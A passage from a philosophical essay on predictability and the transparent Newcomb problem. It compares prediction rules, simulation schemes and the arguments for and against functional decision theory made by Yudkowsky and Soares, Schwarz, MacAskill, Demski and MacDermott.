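Syrakos then makes the predictor part of the system. A computer in a sealed room simulates everything in the room, including its own mechanical arm, which will move the block according to the result. The simulation can't get past the moment when the arm moves, because the movement depends on a result the computer hasn't reached yet.

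Syrakos also argues that a computer can't predict itself completely, even when nothing defies its predictions. Suppose that at any time t it had already worked out its own state at time 2t. That state would contain its forecast for time 4t, which would contain its forecast for 8t, and so on, so a finite memory would have to hold an infinite series of forecasts. The argument is convincing for a forecast of every bit in the computer's memory, but a useful prediction often requires much less. To predict the lamp, Anna only has to know which button she will press.

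In a review of an earlier version of Syrakos's paper, Ehtibar Dzhafarov (2023) objects that the paradox does bear on determinism. He imagines a demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay put in an hour, and that can defy any prediction it makes. Dzhafarov would agree with Syrakos if this were only a version of the liar paradox, but the liar's sentence has no truth value to discover, whereas the demon will in fact either move or stay. So either determinism somehow stops the demon from defying its predictions, or determinism is compatible with unpredictability.

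Dzhafarov is right that there is a fact the demon can't predict, so determinism doesn't imply that every predictor can foresee every event. But Syrakos is also right that this doesn't weaken the connection between causes and effects, because the wiring still fully determines what the lamp does.

### Predictable and announceable

An event is *predictable* if someone can work it out beforehand. A prediction is *announceable* to a person or a device if it would still come true after they received it. An announceable prediction must therefore be self-consistent. Whether a prediction is announceable depends on who receives it. Ben can whisper "off" to a friend without making the prediction false, as long as neither of them tells Anna or touches the buttons.

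The two properties can come apart in either direction, as four lamps with the same two buttons show.

| What controls the lamp at noon | Hidden forecast | Forecast announced with the buttons |
|---|---|---|
| A timer that turns it on | Right, if the forecaster knows about the timer | "On" is right |
| The opposite of the announcement | Right, if the forecaster knows which button Anna will press | Always wrong |
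| The announcement | Right, if the forecaster knows which button Anna will press | Always right |
| A random process | Right only by luck | Right only by luck |

When the lamp does whatever Anna announces, she can't be wrong even if she knows nothing about the wiring, whereas Ben needs to know what she will press. Rummens and Cuypers call such a lamp a fatalist mechanism. A perfect record of announcements therefore doesn't prove that Anna can foresee what the lamp will do, just as always failing with the original lamp doesn't prove that she is ignorant.

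Most events that scientists predict are like the lamp with the timer. Rummens and Cuypers note that calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but astronomers can ignore it and publish the result. Ismael gives the tides in New Zealand as another example and contrasts them with elections, where a published forecast affects who votes.

Takács raises the hardest objection to relying on hidden forecasts, that a predictor can't hide a forecast from itself. Takács accepts that you could correctly predict how Jacob will vote and let him read the prediction after the election. But suppose Peter uses a computer to predict his own decision from the state of his brain. Reading the prediction changes his brain, so the prediction may be out of date. Takács takes this to refute "scientific determinism", the stronger doctrine that every event can in principle be calculated in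 advance.

The objection shows that Peter can't rely on secrecy, but his prediction could still be true. Reading it changes his brain without necessarily changing his decision. Rummens and Cuypers describe someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. He sees no good reason not to, and he helps.

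## What must a predictor predict if the agent will see the result?

A predictor that has to show its forecast to a contrarian can still be right about her if it makes a *conditional prediction*. This is a forecast of what the agent would do if she observed a particular thing, whether or not she ever observes it. For example, the predictor can forecast that she would take both boxes if she saw a million dollars in box B. Her actual choice depends on what she sees, but this forecast stays true even after she sees it, whatever the predictor puts in the box.

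Gary Drescher built his transparent Newcomb problem on a conditional prediction, as he explained to the LessWrong commenter with the tit-for-tat agent. If the agent is a program, his predictor works out what the code returns when its input is a full box, whatever the program actually does. Suppose an agent would one-box on seeing a full box, but the predictor leaves the box empty and she takes both boxes. Drescher accepted that the predictor is wrong about her under his definition, which sounds odd at first because an empty box seems to mean that she will two-box, and she does.

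### How this removes the circle

Let P be the prediction the agent can read off the box, A her act and f, as before, her policy. The simple rule, which fills box B if and only if she will in fact one-box, requires a self-consistent prediction:

P = A and A = f(P).

The contrarian's policy allows none. Drescher's predictor replaces the first equation:

P = f("one-box") and then A = f(P).

We can work these out in order for any policy. The contrarian would two-box if she saw a full box, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She sees the empty box and one-boxes. P and A differ, but the new problem doesn't require them to match. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* can therefore give the predictor perfect accuracy without excluding any agent.

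MacDermott and colleagues turn the repair into a general principle for problems in which the agent sees a prediction. An accurate prediction should depend on her decision rule and never on the decision itself. "Decision rule" is their term for her policy when she has only one decision to make. They draw each problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Since the agent sees the prediction, an arrow runs from the prediction to her decision. If the prediction also depended on her decision, a second arrow would run back and close a loop, and these diagrams can't contain loops. Making the prediction depend on her decision rule instead avoids the loop.

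They add that the problem arises even without backward causation. A contrarian agent would falsify even the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of cases where she one-boxes and empty in 99% of cases where she two-boxes.

### The same agent under different rules

A *prediction rule* specifies which conditional predictions the predictor makes and how it acts on them. Drescher's is a full-box rule, because it depends only on how the agent would respond to a full box. A predictor could equally follow an empty-box rule and fill box B if the agent would one-box after seeing it empty.

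 The table gives each agent's winnings when the predictor makes no mistakes.

| Policy | Full-box rule: fill B if she would one-box on seeing it full | Empty-box rule: fill B if she would one-box on seeing it empty | Simple rule: fill B if she will in fact one-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
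| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 | No consistent filling |

The contrarian does worst of all under the full-box rule and best of all under the empty-box rule. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor foresees that she would leave the $1,000 if she saw an empty box, so it fills the box, and she then takes both. The conformist does well under the full-box rule and badly under the empty-box rule. Only the two committed agents get the same amount under all three rules, because each makes the same choice whether the box is full or empty.

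The transparent Newcomb problem has no best policy until someone states the predictor's rule. Some of the early arguments on LessWrong made no progress because the rule was left unstated. One commenter asked whether the predictor was forecasting the response to a full box, to an empty box or to both, and would not choose a strategy until somebody told him.

He suggested two more rules. Under a strict rule, the predictor leaves box B empty if the agent would two-box in either situation. Under a lenient rule, it fills box B if she would one-box in either. The strict rule gives the conformist $1,000 and the contrarian nothing, while the lenient rule gives the conformist $1,000,000 and the contrarian $1,001,000. These two rules and the two conditional rules in the table are the only ones that always fill the box for a committed one-boxer, never fill it for a committed two-boxer, and decide whether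 to fill it for the conformist and the contrarian by policy alone.

Under the strict rule, an agent who improves her policy one response at a time could stay at $1,000 for good. If she starts out always two-boxing, she wins $1,000. If she then changes only her response to a full box, she becomes a conformist and still wins $1,000. If she instead changes only her response to an empty box, she becomes a contrarian and wins nothing. She has to change both responses together to get the million, so comparing whole policies can gain her $999,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that does this, though the choice of version makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

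Mistakes by the predictor also lead to different average winnings for policies that tie in the table. If each conditional prediction is right 99% of the time, the averages are as follows.

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Conformist | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Contrarian | $10,010 | $990,990 |

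Under the full-box rule, the conformist now beats the committed one-boxer by $10 on average, because one time in a hundred the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and the conformist takes the $1,000 that the one-boxer leaves behind.

### One simulation, two, or one and a half

A predictor could make a conditional prediction by simulating the agent and showing the simulation a box. The simulated agent can see a full box even if the real agent never will. In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, Dawn Drescher (not the Drescher who wrote *Good and Real*) compares several versions of this method, which differ in how many boxes the predictor tries out.

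The scheme that needs the least computation uses a single simulation. If the predictor shows the simulated agent a full box, conformists and committed one-boxers take only box B, while contrarians and committed two-boxers take both boxes. The predictor can't distinguish the agents within each pair, so it fills the box for the first pair and leaves it empty for the second, which is the full-box rule. If it shows the simulated agent an empty box instead, it follows the empty-box rule.

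Two simulations reveal the agent's whole policy. Dawn Drescher's predictor uses them to look for the one prediction that will come true, but there isn't exactly one for the conformist or the contrarian. The predictor therefore needs a default for these agents, chosen in advance.

In the "1.5" scheme, the predictor first simulates the agent seeing box B in one state, either full or empty. A full box means the prediction is that she will take only box B, and an empty one means the prediction is that she will take both boxes. If the simulated agent acts as predicted, the predictor sets up the real box the same way. Otherwise it simulates her seeing the other state. Suppose it starts with a full box. A committed one-boxer takes only box B, so the predictor fills the real box. A committed two-boxer takes both, so the predictor tries the empty box, where she acts as predicted, and leaves the real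 box empty. A conformist, who does whatever is predicted, always passes the first test, so the order of the tests decides whether she finds box B full. A contrarian, who does the opposite, fails both tests, and the predictor falls back on its default.

| Scheme | Always one-box | Always two-box | Conformist | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation, full box | Full | Empty | Full | Empty |
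| One simulation, empty box | Full | Empty | Empty | Full |
| "1.5", full box first | Full | Empty | Full | Default |
| "1.5", empty box first | Full | Empty | Empty | Default |
| Two simulations | Full | Empty | Default | Default |

With the defaults filled in, every row becomes one of the four complete rules. Running two simulations gives the strict rule if the default for everyone is "empty" and the lenient rule if it is "full". The "1.5" scheme that starts with a full box and defaults to "empty" fills exactly the same boxes as a single simulation with a full box, so the extra computing makes no difference in that case.

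The default determines how much the contrarian wins, but no default makes her do what the box seems to predict. A LessWrong commenter proposed the default "trolls get no money", under which she finds the box empty and, if she keeps to her policy, wins nothing. Gary Drescher didn't think a single simulation was essential to his problem, and pointed to a variant in *Good and Real* that uses two.

### What a reliable predictor is reliable about

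Suppose 20 out of 1,000 agents are contrarian, and a predictor that follows the full-box rule gets all 1,000 conditional predictions right. An onlooker who doesn't know the rule takes a full box to mean "she will one-box" and an empty box to mean "she will two-box". He sees 20 people leave $1,000 beside an empty box and concludes that the predictor is right 98% of the time. Contrarians limit the accuracy he records, just as they would for a predictor of acts, but here that accuracy doesn't measure the predictor's skill.

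The onlooker can also greatly overrate a predictor. Suppose a fraud tosses a coin to decide whether to fill each box for 1,000 conformists, who one-box if they see a full box and two-box if they see an empty one. Each conformist's choice matches the prediction her box seems to represent, so the onlooker records a perfect score. But all of them would have one-boxed on seeing a full box, so the conditional prediction was wrong for every conformist whose box the fraud left empty, which is about half of them.

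Under the full-box rule, only a full box tests the forecast, because only then does the agent face the situation the forecast was about. A reliable predictor can still be wrong about many of the agents who see a full box. Suppose that only 100 out of 10,000 agents would one-box on seeing the million, and that the predictor is right about 99% of them and 99% of the rest. It correctly fills 99 boxes and wrongly fills another 99, so half of the agents who find a full box take both boxes. An agent who sees the million therefore can't tell from the 99% figure alone how often people in her position do as predicted.

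Chance opens another gap between predicting a policy and predicting an act. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment on the original problem, with an opaque box, in which a learning program chooses the probability p with which it one-boxes. The predictor reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α),

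where α is its accuracy, from ½ for pure guessing to 1 for a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor thus forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the program does it. But if p is 0.6 and the two draws are independent, forecast and act agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The predictor knows the policy perfectly and does little better than a coin at calling the act.

The program's expected winnings still depend on the forecast. The opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1, so raising p from 0 to 1 costs $1 and increases the expected contents of the opaque box by $10 × (2α − 1). One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff when α exceeds 0.55. The program consistently found the best policy at the accuracies tested.

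### Is the problem "decision-determined"?

The agent's policy matters in all these problems, though some people have doubted that it should. Yudkowsky's distinction between *action-determined* and *decision-determined* problems bears on this doubt. In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what she has already done. In a decision-determined problem, it may also depend on the sort of choice she makes, before or after the fact, but not on how she reaches that choice. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the predictor acts on a choice she has not yet made.

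Nozick's original version fails this test because a footnote says the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin flip therefore does worse than someone who takes only box B after thinking about it.

The commenter who introduced the tit-for-tat agent argued that the transparent problem fails too, because a conformist's choice doesn't determine which prediction the predictor makes. He agreed that Gary Drescher's rule seemed to repair this, since it depends only on how the agent would respond to one sight. Without the rule, he thought, the outcome depended on two decisions and the problem was "left undefined" for half the cases. Vladimir Nesov objected to the whole complaint, arguing that a predictor that meets a contrarian under the simple rule loses, which is a definite outcome.

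Nesov is right about the contrarian if the predictor is allowed to be wrong, but the conformist's winnings under the simple rule still depend on a choice that the rule leaves open. The full-box rule settles both cases, but it doesn't fit a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definition, which mentions only decisions that the agent definitely faces. A two-boxer who finds box B empty never faces a full one. To allow the full-box rule, the definition has to cover decisions she *would* make in situations the problem might have put her in.

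### Is it fair to pay people for what they never do?

One could object that this wider reading is unfair to the two-boxer. She finds an empty box and takes the $1,000. She hasn't turned anything down or defied anyone, yet she has lost a million dollars because of what she would have done with a full box she never saw.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma she faces. A mind reader who pays a million dollars only to followers of EDT is unfair by this standard, as is one who pays people for what they would do in some *other* dilemma. The predictor with the glass box responds only to whether an agent would leave the $1,000 behind, and any agent can be one who would, whatever theory she follows.

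That is a reasonable defence of the full-box rule, but it depends on counting the full box and the empty box as parts of one dilemma. Someone could describe them as two dilemmas, and then the predictor would be paying the agent in one for her behaviour in the other, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unfair. But the agent knows the rule and could have met either box, so she can take both into account when she settles on a policy, and this favours the single description. The empty-box rule is fair on the same grounds, even though defiance earns the most under it, so a fair problem in this sense needn't reward anything that looks like good faith.

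Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the way a copy of Fiona, their model FDT agent, would. Fiona always loses, and agents who follow other theories may win. The game seems to meet the letter of the fairness standard because it refers only to acts, but it is plainly rigged against her. They suggest comparing her result with how a CDT agent does in a game rigged against *him*, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general. One LessWrong commenter doubted that fairness was worth defining and proposed judging decision theories by how well they do on the mix of problems that agents will actually meet.

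### Why the hitchhiker is different

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also makes a conditional prediction, about whether the passenger would pay if rescued. The passenger has only two policies, to pay or not to pay after a rescue, because someone left in the desert has no choice about paying. A passenger left there can't falsify the prediction, so the driver doesn't need a conditional rule to deal with contrarians. She needs one only to ensure that she rescues a passenger who would pay, since under the simple rule she could also predict that he won't pay, leave him behind, and be right.

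Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the two problems are "precisely equivalent" is therefore about the full-box rule. The empty-box rule has no counterpart in Parfit's hitchhiker, because a passenger left in the desert has no choice to make. It would have one if she had a satellite phone and could still send the driver $1,000. She would then have four possible policies, including paying if and only if the driver leaves her behind.

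Without the phone, the driver notices only one of her two kinds of mistake. Suppose she meets 1,000 stranded people, of whom 700 would pay, and she judges 99% of each group correctly. She drives 693 payers and 3 refusers to the city, and leaves 7 payers and 297 refusers in the desert. She sees 3 mistakes in 696 rides, but never learns about the 7 payers she left behind. If she became more suspicious and left 300 payers behind, her record would look just as good to her. To find these mistakes, she would have to drive some of the people she expects not to pay.

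## Should an agent act as predicted after seeing a favourable prediction?

Under the full-box rule, box B contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Once she sees it, the predictor can't take it back, so she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only box B. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, and FDT recommends taking only box B. The theories differ on whether she should count only the outcomes that are still possible, or also those that looked possible before she saw the money.

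### The three calculations

A CDT agent holds the contents of box B fixed, because nothing she does now can change them:

E(V | do(ACT = two-box), OBS = full) = $1,001,000
E(V | do(ACT = one-box), OBS = full) = $1,000,000.

An EDT agent gets the same two figures, since she already knows what is in the box.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation, an FDT agent treats both the forecast and the contents of the box as depending on the output of her decision procedure. She uses the sight of the money to identify which output she is choosing, but not to rule out an empty box.

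Suppose each conditional prediction is right 99% of the time, and let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty. If her procedure outputs "one-box", the box is full 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% she collects $1,000 with probability q:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

If it outputs "two-box", she finds a full box only when the predictor makes a mistake:

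0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

An agent who wants money would take both boxes on seeing box B empty, so q should be 1. The sums are then $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher value for every q, by at least $979,010.

For a hitchhiker who has reached the city, CDT and EDT compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing, so he keeps his money. FDT compares a policy of paying,

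0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990,

with a policy of refusing,

0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

These are the two Newcomb sums with $1,001,000 taken off each.

The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If q = 1 and the predictor's accuracy is α, the gap in both problems is $1,999,000α − $1,000,000, which is positive once α exceeds about 50.03%. With a driver who is right 70% of the time, paying costs $300,700 on average and refusing costs $700,000.

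Nobody disputes this arithmetic. But when the FDT agent evaluates two-boxing, she gives 99% of the weight to the case where the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. Her defenders need to explain why a case she can see is not actual should affect her choice.

### Acting as if you had promised

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT or EDT agent who was warned about the game would bind herself to one-box on seeing a full box, provided she could do so before the predictor made its forecast. By MacDermott and colleagues' figures, this would raise her average winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for a device that binds her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had, which requires neither the warning nor the device.

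The usual reply is that binding yourself beforehand causes the predictor to fill the box, whereas leaving the $1,000 behind afterwards only makes you $1,000 poorer. A CDT agent would therefore refuse the binding device if it were offered after the predictor had left. Parfit took the same view of his hitchhiker case, where a self-interested man stranded in the desert has reason to become trustworthy but no reason to pay the driver once he is rescued.

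Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should recommend its own use. CDT fails this test because it recommends that an agent stop following CDT in future problems of this kind but keep following it in any she is already in. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Their position is coherent, since an agent can be glad that she bound herself yesterday and still see no point in the sacrifice today. But it doesn't help an agent who had no warning, and she will almost certainly find the box empty.

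### Paying for a blindfold

An EDT agent who can't see into box B takes only that box, and she averages $990,000. If she can see into it, she takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and she averages $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold before the predictor makes its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An FDT agent would gain nothing from the blindfold, since she takes only box B whether or not she can see into it.

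This argument doesn't apply to CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see inside them, so the blindfold is worth nothing to her.

A defender of EDT can answer that information often does harm when other people respond to your having it. A hostage may be safer if she never sees her kidnapper's face, and this doesn't show that she reasons badly. But the kidnapper may kill the hostage whatever she intends to do with what she saw, whereas the predictor penalises an agent only if she would take both boxes on seeing the money. She can avoid the penalty by being someone who wouldn't. This leads back to the original question of whether it is rational to be such a person, and then to act like one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the argument about information and the one from precommitment get their force from a third, that FDT agents end up richer.

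### Who gets rich?

Suppose 1,000 FDT agents and 1,000 committed two-boxers play against a predictor that is right about 99% of each group.

| | Agents who see a full box | Winnings of each | Agents who see an empty box | Winnings of each | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-boxers | 10 | $1,001,000 | 990 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

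Yudkowsky and Soares compare how well agents do on average. They say a parent would be delighted to hear that their daughter followed FDT, and they would find it strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents wanted to hide from their children.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) after the editors rejected the paper. He observes that among people who see a million dollars, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. He says the same is true among people who see an empty box, but this depends on the rule. Under the full-box rule, an FDT agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, so FDT agents and two-boxers who see an empty box leave with the same amount, as the table shows.

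Both comparisons are correct. The two-boxers do at least as well in each situation but much worse overall, because they hardly ever see the million. A commenter objected that with a perfect predictor no two-boxer would ever see it, so Schwarz's comparison would concern an impossible case. Schwarz replied that he had a fallible predictor in mind, and the ten two-boxers in the table who see the million are enough for his point.

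Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. He thinks this helps an engineer decide what kind of agent to build but leaves open what an agent should do in a given situation. The engineer could instead build CDT agents who care about other people. Under CDT, a passenger who would feel more than $1,000 worth of guilt at cheating his rescuer will pay her. He no longer faces the problem as stated, though, because its dollar figures already include guilt. A caring CDT agent would still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, but Schwarz says this situation practically never arises in our world.

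He also constructs a case in which FDT agents do worse. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the case unfair because the outcome depends partly on what the father did. But the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin also depends on someone else's behaviour, and they count cooperation there in FDT's favour.

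If richer agents leave more descendants, evolution will favour agents whose decision theory earns them more on average. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explores how FDT differs from CDT and EDT in that setting. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an FDT agent wins about 90 times as much per game, on average, as an agent who takes both boxes, so FDT agents would spread. This won't persuade critics who already grant that the averages favour FDT. The outcome also depends on which games the agents play. If they played only Schwarz's family problem, selection for happiness would favour CDT.

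In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill makes the more general complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares have no single standard of success. Their measures include lifetime utility, averages over repeated play and utility "in expectation". The theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on what he knows. He would hope she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in an opaque box, but CDT if he knew and she didn't, because she would then pick up the extra $1,000. He also thinks it begs the question to say that FDT gets the most expected utility, since the theories disagree about how to calculate it.

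Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, says a theory does well if its policy has the highest expected utility according to the prior, the agent's probabilities before she observed anything. MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that I prefer hummus. By my prior, he argues, I should order avocado. Demski answers in a comment under the essay that the standard applies to whole policies. Even by the prior, "order whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility than "order avocado no matter what". So an updateless agent does use information. She departs from ordinary updating only in cases like the glass box, where what she would do on seeing something affects whether she sees it.

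### The case for taking the money

In the original Newcomb problem, two-boxers rely on the dominance argument that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever box B contains. If box B is transparent, they don't need that argument, because the agent knows what the box contains. Schwarz asks what would happen if you took a particular box, and answers that in ordinary English you would get whatever is in it. The predictor's skill gives you reason to expect certain contents before you look, but no further information about them once you have looked.

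Schwarz makes the point more forcefully with a blackmail case. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single $1 payment to a blackmailer would keep it secret. You will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. He thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing, because a known refuser probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. But you are already being blackmailed, and refusing now can't change that. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage of $1,000,000. If she always targets people who would pay, FDT recommends refusing as long as she mistakenly targets fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those who wouldn't. An FDT agent she targets by mistake will refuse and lose $1,000,000.

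MacAskill turns this intuition into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If the decision-maker is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. An FDT agent who sees a full glass box violates it by taking only that box, which loses her $1,000. In MacAskill's own example, Bomb, an FDT agent loses her life by violating it.

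In Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted you would take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note saying that she predicted "right". You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your behaviour again.

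CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box to save the $100, even though you can see the bomb in it. A policy of taking the left box leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 every time, so FDT favours the left box unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶.

Another comment under the essay points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent in Bomb saw in the left box. If she saw it empty, an updateless agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right box when it holds a bomb. The simulated agent then chooses the left box, so the predictor leaves out the bomb. If some error puts a bomb there anyway, the real agent takes the right box, pays $100 and lives. Bomb therefore counts against FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

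On that reading, Demski accepts the recommendation and denies that it is bizarre. He holds that any statement of a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under the whole arrangement. In Bomb, nearly everyone who would take the left box finds it empty and saves $100. MacAskill describes the problem from the point of view of the one agent in a trillion trillion about whom the predictor was wrong.

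That is a good argument for being someone who would take the left box, but it gives the unlucky agent much less reason to take it. She can accept the argument and still ask why she should die for the sake of an average over possibilities that are no longer open to her. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and the later exchanges support him. Posts that link to MacAskill's essay were still appearing in the summer of 2026, including *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* in June and a July post that proposed recasting such theories as "commitment theory".

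Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from dominance by saying that each decision theory has its own way of imagining the alternatives, and so its own standard for which act dominates. They compare the two-boxer to someone who asks what would happen if a working calculator gave the wrong sum while arithmetic stayed the same. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, also argues that CDT's dominance principle rules out the best act in one case. This shows that an argument from dominance already assumes a particular theory's way of imagining the alternatives. But it doesn't remove the appeal of Guaranteed Payoffs, which needs no alternatives beyond the two boxes in front of you.

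### Good dispositions and bad acts

MacAskill suggests a compromise, which is to assess acts and people separately, each by their expected effects. On this view, which he calls global causal decision theory, taking both boxes is the right act, but someone who expects to meet predictors should be the sort of person who takes only box B. He compares this with chess, where checkmate decides the winner but a player who thinks only about checkmate plays badly. Players need rules of thumb, even though following a good rule sometimes leads to a bad move.

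This is close to Parfit's view of the man in the desert, and it explains why both answers seem attractive. On this view, the disposition is rational but the resulting act is irrational, so there is no contradiction.

Nobody can follow both of MacAskill's recommendations. If the agent is able to act on his verdict when she sees the million, she isn't the sort of person he recommends being, and an accurate predictor will have left her box empty. She has to hope that she won't do what she believes is right when she sees the money. MacAskill considers this an ordinary feature of such theories, since learning that utilitarianism is true might likewise make some people worse at promoting wellbeing. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for a way of deciding that an agent can both endorse and use. The dispute is therefore partly about how to use a word, but the agent still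 has to decide whether to take the $1,000.

### The two ingredients of FDT

Schwarz and MacAskill also object to how FDT imagines alternatives. An FDT agent supposes that her decision procedure, regarded as a mathematical function, gives an output it doesn't in fact give. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, so this one would imply both that the box is empty and that it contains a million. MacAskill says that without an account of such suppositions, FDT is only "a promissory note".

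MacDermott and colleagues show that a defender of one-boxing in front of the glass box doesn't need these suppositions. In their diagrams, called mechanised causal graphs, an agent's policy influences both the prediction and her act, and both influence her winnings. Her policy's effect on her winnings is worth $1,000 through the act and $1,000,000 through the prediction.

CDT and EDT agents treat the prediction as known once they have seen it, so they count only the first route. An FDT agent calculates

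E(V | do(POLICY = f)),

with no mention of what she has observed, so both routes count.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT makes two independent changes to CDT. It is updateless, and it uses a *logical* notion of causation, on which setting an agent's policy changes what her source code does wherever it runs. The second change matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same code. Changing her own policy by physical means leaves her twin's the same, but changing what the code does changes her twin's policy too. MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts for six theories separate the two changes.

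| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In the transparent problem, all the updateless theories recommend one-boxing and all the others recommend two-boxing, whatever notion of dependence they use. An updateless agent with an ordinary view of causes can therefore leave the $1,000 behind, because her policy existed before the prediction and helped to cause it.

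It is tempting to think that choosing a policy instead of an act is enough. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it isn't, if the agent still takes her observation into account:

E(V | do(POLICY = two-box on full), OBS = full) = $1,001,000
E(V | do(POLICY = one-box on full), OBS = full) = $1,000,000.

To arrive at one-boxing, she has to choose a policy instead of an act and also ignore her observation that the box is full. If she chooses a policy but treats the full box as given, the policy can affect her winnings only through her act, and she gets the same figures as CDT. If she ignores the observation but still chooses an act the way CDT does, her act doesn't change the probability that the box is full, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

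The result doesn't answer every objection to FDT. MacAskill notes that a predictor could go by nationality if Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box. Suppose the driver in the desert picks up anyone with a Scottish accent because most Scots pay. A passenger's policy doesn't affect his accent, so neither FDT nor updateless CDT gives him a reason to pay. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in the corresponding version of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill thinks the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes its predictions.

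### The digit of pi

Drescher devised a variant in which updating can mislead an agent in a stranger way. It uses a digit of pi so far along that the agent has no idea what it is. The predictor knows the digit and makes no mistakes. It fills box B if either the agent would one-box on seeing a full box or the digit is zero, but not both. If box B is empty, the agent takes the $1,000.

| | Digit is zero (1 chance in 10) | Digit is not zero (9 chances in 10) | Average |
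|---|---|---|---|
| Would one-box on seeing a full box | Empty: $1,000 | Full: $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Would two-box on seeing a full box | Full: $1,001,000 | Empty: $1,000 | $101,000 |

Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, has a problem with this case. Its agent also chooses an output for her decision procedure, but she first updates on what she sees. Seeing a full box tells her that exactly one of the two statements is true, so the digit is zero if she two-boxes and not zero if she one-boxes. She reasons as if she could choose a digit of pi, and takes both boxes because the million is there either way.

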